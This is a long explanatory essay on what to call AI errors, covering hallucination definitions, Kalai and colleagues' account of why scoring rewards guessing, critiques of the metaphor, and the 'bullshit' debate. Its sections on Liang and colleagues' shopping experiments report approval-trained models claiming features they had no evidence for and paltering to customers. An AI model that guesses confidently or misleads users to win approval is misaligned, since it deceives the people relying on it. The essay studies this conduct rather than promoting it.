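Maleki and colleagues searched 14 databases for work published between January 2013 and October 2023. They found 333 papers that defined hallucination in language models, either in their own words or by citing someone else's, but the definitions did not agree. Even within translation, one paper described hallucinated output as "fluent but inadequate" and another as "abnormal and unrelated". A definition from medicine covers inaccurate statements that the model "falsely believes to be correct", which presupposes that models have beliefs. One from finance covers text that a model writes without a solid conceptual framework, but such text could still be accurate. The reviewers also looked at the popular press, and they interpreted a *Forbes* article as using "AI hallucination" for people's unrealistic ideas about building human-level AI.

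As of February 2026, the definitions were still inconsistent and sometimes contradictory, according to *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*.

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot about ending a lease early, and the chatbot cites *Harlow v. Denby Estates*, a case that doesn't exist. The tenant then pastes in the lease, which requires 60 days' notice, and the chatbot reports that it requires 30. The table applies several current definitions of "hallucination" to these two different kinds of mistake.

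| What counts as a hallucination | The invented case | The misread lease |
|---|---|---|
| A plausible falsehood | Yes | Yes |
| Output that contradicts a document the user supplied | No, because there was no document yet | Yes |
| Output that the supplied document neither supports nor contradicts | Only if the tenant had already pasted in the lease | No |
| False information that the training data doesn't support | Yes | Hard to say, since the lease was never in the training data |
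| Output that violates the context, is irrelevant or "deviates from user expectations" | Yes | Yes |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) adopts the "plausible falsehood" definition. The two definitions that refer to a supplied document come from research on summaries, where specialists call output that contradicts the document "intrinsic" and output that can't be verified from it "extrinsic". But Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" for output that contradicts the training data or the outside world, so the invented case is extrinsic under their definition whether or not the tenant supplied a document. Two research teams using different definitions could test the same chatbot on the same questions and accurately report different hallucination rates.

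The wording about user expectations comes from *The impact of AI hallucination on the chatbot service quality in e-commerce*, published in October 2026. That wording is broad enough to cover correct answers. If the tenant hoped to leave within a month and the chatbot accurately said the lease requires 60 days, that answer would deviate from the tenant's expectations.

Some researchers now divide hallucinations into types instead. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review from November 2026, separates citation hallucinations from those that conflict with the user's input. This is more useful to the tenant because the two errors need different checks. Searching court records would expose the invented case, and rereading the lease would expose the wrong notice period.

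### Why do models state falsehoods?

Three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. The researchers argue that such errors are not mysterious and would arise even if a model's training text contained no mistakes.

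Their argument begins with an easier task than writing, which is to look at a sentence and decide whether it is valid. Any language model can be made to do this, by accepting the sentences to which it gives a high enough probability and rejecting the rest. A model that seldom wrote falsehoods would therefore be good at spotting them. It follows that if the falsehoods on some subject are impossible to spot, the model will write some. Leaving out two correction terms, the result is

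rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged sentences

where half of the sentences to be judged are valid and half are false.

Spelling follows patterns, so models rarely misspell words. Birthdays don't follow any pattern, and a model can only know the ones in its training text. To estimate how many are missing, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If an angler catches many species of fish only once, the lake probably holds many more that the angler hasn't caught. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about a fifth of the birthdays that come up in further text of the same kind will be new to the model. A model fresh from pretraining should then get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The full version, which holds with at least 99 percent probability when the facts are random and independent, is

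error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the share that state a fact mentioned only once, and 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person. The last term, *δ*, measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the training text. If *s* is 0.20 and *N* is 100 million, the bound is about 0.18 − *δ*.

The theorem applies to models that have learned to imitate text well and have had no further training, so it does not show that falsehoods are inevitable. A system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never state a falsehood. It would also match the training text poorly, so *δ* would be large and the bound would be uninformative.

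Other research supports the emphasis on rare facts. *PhantomBench* (2026) describes it as well established that models are more likely to make things up about concepts that appear less often in their pretraining data. In its own tests, models responded to nonexistent concepts much as they do to rare ones. Specialist terms are common in law and medicine, and people often ask chatbots about these fields because they can't judge the answers themselves.

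Rarity doesn't explain the misread lease, since the correct number was in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues attribute some such mistakes to a model that is badly suited to the task. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Models process text as tokens rather than letters, and this word may reach them as D/EEP/SEE/K. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer. The November 2026 medical review cites a study in which more than 64 percent of the hallucinations involved faulty reasoning rather than missing knowledge, but warns that this figure comes from one dataset.

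Bad sources cause errors too. In February 2025 Google's AI search summaries presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. Shao (2025) uses the case in *New sources of inaccuracy?* to show that a web search can add errors as well as remove them.

### How a test can reward guessing

In the later stages of training, developers try to reduce the number of false statements a model makes. Kalai and colleagues think these efforts have had limited success partly because of how the field scores its models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

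In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, two models can each reliably answer 60 correctly. On the other 40, a guess has a one-in-ten chance of being right. One model answers "I don't know" to those 40, and the other always guesses.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score with one point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful model | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Guessing model | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | 28 |

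With the usual scoring, the guessing model ranks higher despite 36 false statements. Subtracting a point for each error reverses the order. Kalai and colleagues would go further and state a confidence threshold *t* in each question's instructions, with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

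points from answering, which is more than zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of one point, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of nine.

Something similar happens with real models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and declined to answer 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined 52 percent. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini two percentage points ahead, but subtracting a point for each error would give it −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4.

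Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They prove that on such a test, declining to answer is never the best strategy. The proof doesn't show how many of a chatbot's errors are due to scoring, and OpenAI itself says that tests "do not directly cause" hallucinations. The comparison on SimpleQA also shows that a company can train a model to decline to answer even though most scoreboards penalize doing so.

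Companies have commercial reasons to limit how often their chatbots decline to answer. Mikhail Parakhin, who led Bing at Microsoft, wrote in February 2023 that developers could clamp down on hallucinations, but that the result was "super-boring" because the system answered "I don't know" all the time (Willison, 2023). He thought the real fault was that the chatbot sounded too confident. Developers are still working on what Tait requested in his report more than 40 years ago, a program that reports when it can't do the job.

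### How often are models wrong in 2026?

Hallucination rates depend on the task and on what researchers count. In 2023 the startup Vectara measured rates of about 3 percent for OpenAI's models and 27 percent for a Google system, according to Northeastern Global News' *What are AI chatbots actually doing when they ‘hallucinate’?*. Those systems are long out of date, but results still vary at least as widely. Shao cites a 2025 study in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6 percent of its academic references on scientific topics where experts largely agree. By contrast, *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, from January 2026, reported hallucinations in 74.4 percent of 2,520 assessments of X-ray, CT and MRI images. Nearly all were findings that weren't in the image. The study tested general-purpose models that are now old, such as Gemini 2.0, so the result is weak evidence about the best systems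 available today.

In May 2026, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* described an overall trend towards fewer errors that are harder to notice, and reported a worry that people will stop checking. If they check less, they might end up worse off even though the chatbot has improved. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 percent of its answers wrong, and a user who distrusts it checks nine answers in ten. If every check catches any error, the user misses one error per 100 answers. If the error rate falls to 2 percent and the user relaxes and checks only one answer in ten, the user misses 1.8 errors per 100 answers.

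### What critics object to

The most obvious complaint about "hallucination" is that a language model has no sense impressions and no beliefs in the ordinary sense, as Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu argue in Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating. It's Bullshitting* (2023).

The philosophers Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, develop this into a detailed argument. They start from Lakoff and Johnson's theory of metaphor and add three ways a metaphor can fail. The two things may be too different, as in "snakes are just big worms". Their parts may not match up in any workable way, as in "mathematics is poetry". Or the concept used to explain the other may itself be unclear, as in "life is hell".

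They think "hallucination" fails in all three ways. Hallucinations are conscious experiences, and there is no evidence that chatbots have such experiences. Hallucinations are also failures of perception, whereas a chatbot that writes a false sentence is producing language, which psychologists treat as a kind of action. Finally, researchers don't agree about what human hallucinations are. Some study the voices that people with schizophrenia hear, and others study visual illusions without a stimulus. Many healthy people hallucinate after a bereavement.

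The point about perception is weaker for systems that process images. When a model reports a lesion on a clean scan, it has described the image incorrectly, and "hallucination" fits that error better than it fits an invented court case. Pantsar and Fabry discuss only text but say that their arguments also apply to other media. The argument about consciousness does, but the one about perception and action needs more work.

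Doctors have a different concern, that the word links a machine's failures to a symptom of mental illness. In *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in 2023, the psychiatrist Søren Østergaard and the computing researcher Kristoffer Nielbo called the metaphor imprecise and potentially stigmatizing, according to *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*, from their university's Center for Humanities Computing. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023) share this concern in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"* and, more oddly, add that the word may stigmatize AI systems. People with Alzheimer's disease can hallucinate, so someone reading an introduction to language models for dementia care may need the word for both patients and software. Finding out whether the AI usage makes anyone think worse of patients would take a study of readers, because clinical authority can't settle it.

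OpenAI uses the term "hallucination" in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, but Pantsar and Fabry point to a footnote in which the company acknowledges that the term may encourage people to see the model as human and to misunderstand how it learns.

Critics also complain that the word makes a predictable result look like an accident. The Wire Science cites ChatGPT's claim that 2.5 billion people live on Mars. The model was working as intended, because its designers built it to produce plausible replies and to guess when its data ran out. Tshilidzi Marwala, in United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* (2025), argues that the word "lets developers and companies off the hook" by presenting a foreseeable flaw as an almost charming quirk of the machine. Marwala overstates the case by adding that the systems have no built-in way to say "I don't know", since OpenAI's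 newer model did so on about half of the SimpleQA questions. But this strengthens the point about responsibility, because it shows that developers partly control how often a model guesses.

People can use the word and still discuss these causes. Tait used it and blamed the program's design, and Kalai and colleagues use it while blaming training and scoring. Their remedy, however, leaves each company with fairly little responsibility, because they want the whole field to rewrite its main tests. Any one company could also decide to release a more cautious model.

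Pearson objects that calling false output "hallucination" implies that true output is produced differently, when the same procedure produces both. Pearson would rather revive the word's broader sense from image processing.

This is correct about the procedure, but it can wrongly suggest that nothing distinguishes good answers from bad ones. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that activity inside a model carries information about whether its answer is accurate. Before its later training, GPT-4 was also well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that the probabilities it gave to answers roughly matched how often they were right. A model can use the same process for a famous case and an obscure one and still be much more reliable about the famous one.

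### Does it matter where a word came from?

One defense of "hallucination" is that technical words often drift from their original meanings. People understand that a computer virus isn't a disease and that computer memory isn't like a person's memory of childhood. They learned those meanings from use, and they may have learned the new meaning of "hallucination" the same way. In February 2023, Roose explained the term to newspaper readers in only a few words. By that August, AuntMinnie quoted the radiologist Rajesh Bhayana using it as a standard term for nonsense from a chatbot.

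Pantsar and Fabry call a version of this defense the "mere language use objection" and give several replies to it. Scholars who argue for one metaphor over another evidently think the choice matters. Metaphors help people understand unfamiliar subjects, so a bad one can hinder understanding. And although everybody knows that a thermostat doesn't literally want anything, some people may take "ChatGPT hallucinates" literally, come to believe that chatbots have perceptions and feelings, and rely on them for emotional advice.

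The thermostat comparison is their best reply. A chatbot converses and apologizes, so people are more tempted to take "hallucination" literally than "computer virus". But they describe this as a risk, and they have no evidence that the word has misled anyone. A user who believes that a chatbot has feelings may well have got the idea from talking to it.

Another objection to Pantsar and Fabry is that they hold an everyday word to the standards of philosophy and psychiatry. They answer that ordinary people don't agree on the meaning of "hallucination" either, and cite research showing that people differ over what "vision", "pain" and "lying" mean. But if people had to agree exactly on a word's meaning before using it as a metaphor, they could use hardly any metaphors, and would lose many that Pantsar and Fabry accept as useful.

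### "Confabulation", "fabrication" and "mirage"

"Confabulation" is the most popular replacement. In psychiatry it means filling a gap in memory with an invention, without intending to deceive. Bergstrom and Ogbunu think it comes closer than "hallucination" to what a model does, though they prefer "bullshit". Joseph Thornton, a psychiatrist who co-wrote the article with Hatem and Simmons, recommended "confabulation" in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2023. He noted that people who confabulate usually produce logical, well-formed statements, and gave a chatbot's made-up references as a similar example.

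The tenant's invented court case fits this description well, but the misread lease doesn't, because there was no gap to fill. Teva Brender, the doctor to whom Thornton was replying, agreed that people should abandon "hallucination" but objected that the phrase "without the intention of deceit" still brings in intention. Pantsar and Fabry add that people who confabulate about the past seem to remember events from their own lives, whereas a chatbot has no life to remember. They also note that psychologists define confabulation in several ways. Confabulation is also a psychiatric symptom, so switching to that word does little about stigma. Marwala rejects "psychiatric poetry" at the end of the article, yet suggests "model confabulation" as one of the replacements.

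AI researchers have given "confabulation" a narrower meaning. According to the nuclear medicine paper, Farquhar and colleagues use it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that they change when someone repeats the same question. The three birthdays DeepSeek gave for Kalai are confabulations in this sense, but a popular myth that a model repeats every time is not. The distinction is useful because asking again can expose an arbitrary error but not a consistent one. A reader who knows only the psychiatric meaning would miss this distinction.

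Maleki and colleagues recommend "fabrication" because it isn't a psychiatric term. It is also more specific than "hallucination". The radiology researchers used it for findings that a model made up, and counted mistakes about the body part or type of scan separately. But people usually say "fabricated" about someone who meant to deceive, such as a scientist who commits fraud by fabricating data. So although the word doesn't suggest illness, it may suggest guilt. Like "confabulation", it also doesn't naturally cover the misread lease.

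Maleki and colleagues also like "stochastic parroting" as a name for the cause of fabrication, but a parrot repeats what it has heard, and *Harlow v. Denby Estates* was invented. Østergaard and Nielbo suggest names for errors in reasoning, such as "hasty generalization" and "non sequitur". These are precise when a model draws a bad conclusion, but an invented case isn't a conclusion. Hatem and colleagues prefer "AI misinformation", which describes the effect on the reader but not how the error arose.

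"Mirage" is less common and doesn't appear among the alternatives that Maleki and colleagues collected. A mirage is a physical effect of light bending through warm air, and a camera can photograph it, so any mistake is in how the observer interprets it. Applied to a chatbot, the word has the advantage of describing the reader's mistake, which is to see fluent text and assume there is knowledge behind it. But the weather causes mirages and nobody is to blame for them, so "mirage" has the same problem with responsibility as "hallucination". It also suggests that the reader could have known better, which is unfair to someone who had no way to check.

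Pantsar and Fabry would rather avoid metaphors based on the human mind. They ask what anyone would lose by calling the output "inaccurate", "factually incorrect" or just "wrong". Researchers would lose some precision, since a wrong sum and an invented court case are both incorrect but have different causes. That is a reason to describe errors more specifically, which doesn't require technical terms. "The chatbot cited a case that doesn't exist" and "the chatbot got the tenant's notice period wrong" are slightly longer than "the chatbot hallucinated", but they show the tenant what to check.

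## Is "bullshit" a more accurate word?

Other critics of "hallucination" wanted a harsher word rather than a plainer one. In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release, the business professor Ethan Mollick called AI a "consummate bullshitter" in the *Harvard Business Review*. Bergstrom and Ogbunu made a similar case in *Undark* the following April. The best-known version is "ChatGPT is bullshit", a June 2024 paper by the University of Glasgow philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater. According to *Times Higher Education*, it had more than 400,000 reads within weeks.

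### Frankfurt's liar and bullshitter

The paper takes its definition from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who published "On Bullshit" as an essay in 1986 and as a short book in 2005, when it became a surprise bestseller. Frankfurt distinguishes bullshit from lying, which requires keeping track of the truth. A salesman who wants to lie about whether a car has crashed must first have a view on whether it has, so that he can say the opposite. Frankfurt describes the liar and the honest person as playing "on opposite sides, so to speak, in the same game". The bullshitter is outside that game because he doesn't mind whether what he says is true. For example, a salesman might say the car had one careful owner because that is what salesmen say, without having looked into who owned it.

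A true statement can still be bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes his explanation that the bullshitter hides the fact that he is trying neither to report the truth nor to conceal it. Frankfurt thought this more dangerous than lying, because people who talk this way too often can lose the habit of paying attention to how things are.

*Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (Fisher, 2024) uses a four-condition summary of Frankfurt's view. The bullshitter doesn't care whether what she says is true, doesn't care what her audience ends up believing, intends to hide that she is bullshitting, and isn't lying. Fisher's example is a visiting politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do. Philosophers have offered counterexamples to all four conditions. *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*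 (Stokke and Fallis, 2025) identifies indifference to truth and falsity as what Frankfurt noticed, and most of the argument about chatbots is over that condition.

### The argument of "ChatGPT is bullshit"

Hicks, Humphries and Slater call bullshit "hard" when it is meant to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, and "soft" when it isn't. They distinguish the two because some of Frankfurt's examples involve no such deception. In one, Fania Pascal told her friend Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had just been run over. She wasn't trying to mislead him about how much she knew about injured dogs.

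Their argument that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit goes like this:

1. An utterance is bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to whether it is true.
2. ChatGPT either has intentions or has none.
3. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths, so it is indifferent to them.
4. If it has some, they reflect its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing text rather than accurate text. So it is indifferent to truth in this case too.
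5. Either way, what ChatGPT produces is bullshit.

Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT can bullshit even if it has no intentions, because unlike a rock, which also has none, it produces meaningful sentences that look like claims about the world. They also accept that ChatGPT will be right more often than chance, because true sentences tend to be likely ones. But human bullshitters often say true things too, which is partly why people believe them.

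Hicks and colleagues are less confident about hard bullshit. Their argument for it compares training to artificial selection. Developers kept adjusting ChatGPT until it sounded like a person in conversation, so sounding like a person is its function, and some philosophers think functions of this kind resemble intentions. On that view, ChatGPT is trying to pass itself off as something it isn't. They say this argument depends on controversial theories of mind and meaning, and they treat only soft bullshit as established. They add that even if ChatGPT intends nothing, somebody is usually being deceptive, such as a student who hands in its essay as their own.

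The third step is too broad, because it would also make a pocket calculator a soft bullshitter. A calculator has no intentions, and "7 × 8 = 56" is a meaningful claim. The natural reply is that engineers design calculators to be right, but then the argument depends on whether developers design LLMs to be right.

### Three practical reasons for the word

In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, the three philosophers explain why they think the choice of word matters. They argue that misleading terms make people misunderstand how the technology works, which they consider bad in itself. They also think wording changes how people treat a technology. The name "self driving" has given some drivers a false sense of security, and a Google employee came to believe that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. They hope "bullshit machine" will make people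 less inclined to imagine that a program has a mind. Finally, they worry that treating a program as an agent takes blame away from the people who build and use it.

The last of these is a question for experiments, but "bullshit" seems an odd choice for avoiding talk of minds. In ordinary life only people bullshit, and we blame them for it. The argument for hard bullshit even gives ChatGPT something close to an intention to deceive. "Bullshit machine" is better in this respect, because a machine has a manufacturer we can blame. But the three also write "It's just bullshitting", which puts the blame back on the chatbot.

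### Which premises do critics reject?

Gunkel and Coghlan point out that not caring is something people do, which counts against inferring that a system is indifferent because it has no intentions. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a blog post on a Springer Nature site, makes a similar objection more bluntly, calling the inference a category mistake, like saying that a mathematical function is indifferent to its output. The post also accuses AI systems that imitate scientific expertise of "synthetic epistemic fraud, even in the absence of intention". But "fraud" attributes human traits to AI at least as much as "bullshit" does, so the post makes the same mistake.

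Fisher shares the doubt that a mindless machine can be indifferent, and also doubts that it can say anything. The wind in the trees can make a sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet. Fisher therefore defines "mindless bullshitting" by procedure rather than mental state, as answering a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. By this definition, LLMs bullshit when they only predict the next word, but Fisher denies that their design forces them to do so every time.

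In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. Fisher knew of no such incident, but ChatGPT described a garden party in the summer of 1992 from which Major emerged soaked and smiling. In November it answered the same question correctly, that there was no record of this. Fisher acknowledges that other users could still get false stories from it, so the change may have been luck. But Fisher argues that developers could build in checks against false answers, by having the system compare a draft with published sources before showing it, pass calculations to other software, or retrieve a passage instead of composing one. These methods were unreliable in 2024, but many chatbots now search the web or run code before they answer.

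Fisher's test is useful because users can often see whether a chatbot has looked something up. But the test is easy to pass, because Fisher requires neither a true answer nor a good source. The Google summary that reported an April Fool's story about microscopic bees was based on a source, so it presumably wasn't bullshit in this sense. A user who heard that a chatbot had stopped bullshitting would probably expect more than an answer based on a source.

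Hicks and colleagues considered databases and search engines in their paper and doubted that they help much. They pointed out that a model writes its query the way it writes everything else, by estimating what looks likely, and then uses the results to make its answer more convincing. That description is fair, but the chatbot's answer will still usually change when the data change, as with the train timetable, and this is much of what we want from a source that cares about the truth.

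Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, offers a short guide to calling bullshit on ChatGPT and asks when doing so is a good idea and when it might not be. This mainly challenges the practical advice of Hicks and colleagues, who want people to use the word for everything a chatbot writes, whatever the occasion.

Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, finds all three of these replies inadequate, complaining that earlier critics addressed the argument on its own terms only in part or not at all. The complaint is understandable in Fisher's case, since changing the definition of bullshitting doesn't show that the original argument fails. Routledge's article appeared in *Ethics and Information Technology*, which had also published Hicks and colleagues, Fisher, and Gunkel and Coghlan.

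Routledge rejects two premises. One is that indifference to truth is enough for bullshit. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, a shorter version for Times Higher Education, Routledge gives the example of an actor rehearsing a script, who doesn't care whether the lines are true but isn't bullshitting. Routledge argues that Frankfurt's bullshitter also has an ulterior motive, which a chatbot lacks. This reading of Frankfurt is right, but the comparison with an actor is too generous to chatbots. People don't expect a script to inform them, but they do ask chatbots for financial advice and treat the reply as advice. The company behind the chatbot may also have an ulterior motive, such as selling subscriptions.

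Routledge also rejects the premise that LLMs are indifferent to truth. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but people can use it to find north because the field lines up well enough with geographic north. Similarly, an LLM responds to patterns in text, but the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the one that makes the sentence true.

The analogy also works for failures. A compass is useless near the magnetic pole, and LLMs are least reliable on subjects their training text rarely covers, such as Kalai's birthday. Hicks and colleagues had already accepted that likely sentences tend to be true. They agree with Routledge about much of how LLMs behave, but disagree about whether being right as a by-product of producing likely sentences counts as following the truth.

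### Does the argument apply to models trained on checkable answers?

In their case for hard bullshit, Hicks and colleagues argue that what developers select for determines what a system is for. A compass, for example, is for finding north partly because manufacturers discard the ones that don't point there. Hicks and colleagues described a system trained to predict text, but developers now also train models to write programs that pass tests and to solve problems with known solutions. If selecting for human-sounding text gives a model something like the aim of sounding human, then selecting for correct answers should give it something like the aim of being correct.

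Hicks and colleagues could consistently say that "bullshit" fitted the ChatGPT of 2024 but doesn't fit every system sold under that name today. In their 2024 paper, they mention OpenAI's plans to train models in step-by-step reasoning and doubt that this will completely solve the problem, but they also question whether the result would be "a large language model, rather than some broader form of AI".

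Training on checkable answers has limits, though. It rewards whatever passes the check, and a program can pass all its tests and still contain a bug. Developers also rely on human ratings for the many questions that have no checkable answer, such as whether to accept a job offer. *The intellectual bankruptcy of anti-AI academic alarmism*, a rebuttal of two other academics who used Frankfurt's term, calls generative AI "accuracy-driven". That overstates the role of accuracy, because people may give high ratings to answers that please them. "Indifferent to truth" may fit a model recommending a television, but it doesn't fit the same model writing a proof in Lean, where one false step means failure.

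### Measuring indifference to truth

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to turn Frankfurt's idea into a number. They first ask a model a multiple-choice question and treat the probability it gives to an answer as its belief. Then they compare this with what the model tells a user. Their Bullshit Index is

index = 1 − |*r*|, where *r* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)/*σ* × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

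Here *μ*₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it tells users are true, and *μ*₀ is its average belief in those it tells them are false. The spread (standard deviation) of all its beliefs is *σ*, and *q* is the share of statements it tells users are true. The result, *r*, is a correlation between −1 and 1.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot which of four televisions have an OLED screen. The table shows the chatbot's beliefs and four ways it might answer.

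| | TV A | TV B | TV C | TV D | *r* | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that it is OLED | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | | |
| Honest answers | Yes | Yes | No | No | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Lies | No | No | Yes | Yes | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Answers unrelated to belief | Yes | No | No | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Eager sales talk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.65 | 0.35 |

For the honest answers, *μ*₁ is 0.85, *μ*₀ is 0.15, *σ* is about 0.354 and *q* is 0.5, so *r* is 0.70/0.354 × 0.5, or 0.99. The liar's *r* has the opposite sign, but the liar gets the same index as the honest chatbot, which fits Frankfurt's image of two players in one game.

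The index doesn't measure accuracy. If C and D turned out to be the OLED televisions instead of A and B, the honest chatbot would be wrong about every television and still score 0.01. This is useful because better information can correct a mistaken chatbot, while an indifferent one needs different training. More strangely, a chatbot that says yes to everything has no index, since there are no "no" answers from which to calculate *μ*₀, although Frankfurt would surely have counted a salesman who did the same as a bullshitter.

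Liang and colleagues used the index to study training on human approval. They compared two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, with versions trained for shoppers' immediate satisfaction. The test had 1,200 shopping scenarios, each with three variants: the chatbot's private information showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, showed that it lacked the feature, or left the matter open. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature.

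| Chatbot's information | Before approval training | After approval training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After the training, more than 80 percent of responses got the top rating for satisfaction, and the index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues found that the model had stopped reporting the information it had about the products, more than it had become confused about them. In one scenario, a customer wanted an OLED television. Before the training, Llama-2-7b said that two of the options didn't specify their screen type. Afterwards, it said these two could offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colors.

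This is the best evidence that "bullshit" describes something real in LLMs, but it also counts against the claim that everything they produce is bullshit. Before the approval training, the model's claims matched its information fairly well. Indifference to truth seems to come in degrees and to depend on what developers reward. These are small, old models, so we can't infer much from the percentages about a leading chatbot in 2026. But a company that rewards immediate satisfaction today has the same incentive problem.

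The researchers also built BullshitEval, a test whose 2,400 scenarios combine 100 assistant roles, such as a car salesperson or a financial adviser pitching a risky fund, with four sets of background information per role and six types of question. Another AI model checked the answers for empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements. An adviser palters by praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its risks. "Hallucination" doesn't cover this, because every sentence may be accurate. In the shopping test, paltering was the most harmful of the four habits after approval training, and its estimated harm to shoppers had nearly doubled.

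In two studies with 1,200 and 300 participants, people agreed only slightly more than chance on which answers were bullshit. Their agreement ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The AI judge matched the majority of human raters 70 to 90 percent of the time, but a majority means less when the raters differ this much. Weasel words are an obvious source of trouble because honest scientists often have to hedge in the same way. One of the paper's examples is a claim that a product "may" help in "some" cases.

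The index scores of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o are weak evidence that these models are almost completely indifferent to truth. Liang and colleagues calculated both scores only from scenarios in which the product had a known drawback. An honest chatbot would disclose every drawback, so its answers would vary too little for a correlation to mean much. GPT-4o-mini's score also doesn't match the correlation of −0.48 given in the paper, which would make the index 0.52. A correlation of −0.048 would give 0.952, so someone may have misplaced a decimal point.

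### What does the swear word add?

The most obvious benefit of the word "bullshit" is that it attracts attention. When Language Log posted about the 2024 paper, one reader commented that people had been calling ChatGPT a Frankfurtian bullshit engine ever since it came out. The paper added the distinction between hard and soft bullshit, but that alone seems unlikely to have attracted 400,000 reads. A title about "indifference to truth-values" would probably have attracted far fewer.

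The word also offends people, which limits where writers can use it. A hospital that wanted to warn patients about its chatbot would need a different word. KMWorld's *On Chat AI and BS*, a column in a trade magazine, prints the paper's title with an asterisk and then switches to "BS". Its author also disagrees with the paper, arguing that LLMs and human bullshitters don't have quite the same problem with the truth.

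A more serious problem is that the everyday meaning, roughly "nonsense", easily replaces Frankfurt's. Mollick said that he meant the word "in a technical sense", but then defined bullshit as "convincing-sounding nonsense, devoid of truth", although bullshit in Frankfurt's sense can be true. Hicks and colleagues also use the everyday sense when they end their Scientific American article by telling readers to "call bullshit" on anyone who says "hallucination". Because they offer the word as a replacement for "hallucination", readers may apply it only to errors, although their paper's central claim is that correct answers are bullshit too. LaCroix and colleagues' complaint about technical terms that call up a familiar human meaning also applies here.

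Some researchers have deliberately moved away from Frankfurt's definition. Wyatt, in *Output first*, proposes judging LLM bullshit by output quality. *The BS-Meter* (2024) looks for sloppy content in text and examines whether human writing already contained it. Both approaches avoid the question of what a machine can care about. But if bullshit is just poor text, a good answer can't be bullshit, and people can no longer use the word to warn that a chatbot may sound equally sure whether or not it has checked.

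The two meanings lead to different advice. Someone who thinks ChatGPT's answers are nonsense will avoid it, while someone who thinks they are unchecked will check them. Hicks told Times Higher Education he hoped the term might dissuade students from using ChatGPT. Routledge considers this counterproductive because it encourages universities to ban AI or design assessments around it when they could be teaching students to question its output. In a survey Routledge cites, 88 percent of undergraduates in 2025 had used generative AI for an assessment, up from 53 percent in 2024. The paper didn't reverse the trend, though the survey can't show whether use would have grown faster without it.

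Routledge would prefer memorable names for particular faults, such as "botsplaining" for confident explanations with no basis and "botlicking" for flattery. These names at least don't apply to correct and useful answers. But they imply that the bot is to blame, even though developers can make a model less truthful by training it to please customers, as the shopping experiment shows.

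## How did "slop" spread, and what does it cover?

"Slop" as a term for AI content came from internet users complaining about what they saw online, whereas "stochastic parrot" and the technical sense of "bullshit" came from academics. According to Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025), "slop" meant soft mud in the 1700s, food waste (as in "pig slop") in the 1800s, and later anything of little or no value.

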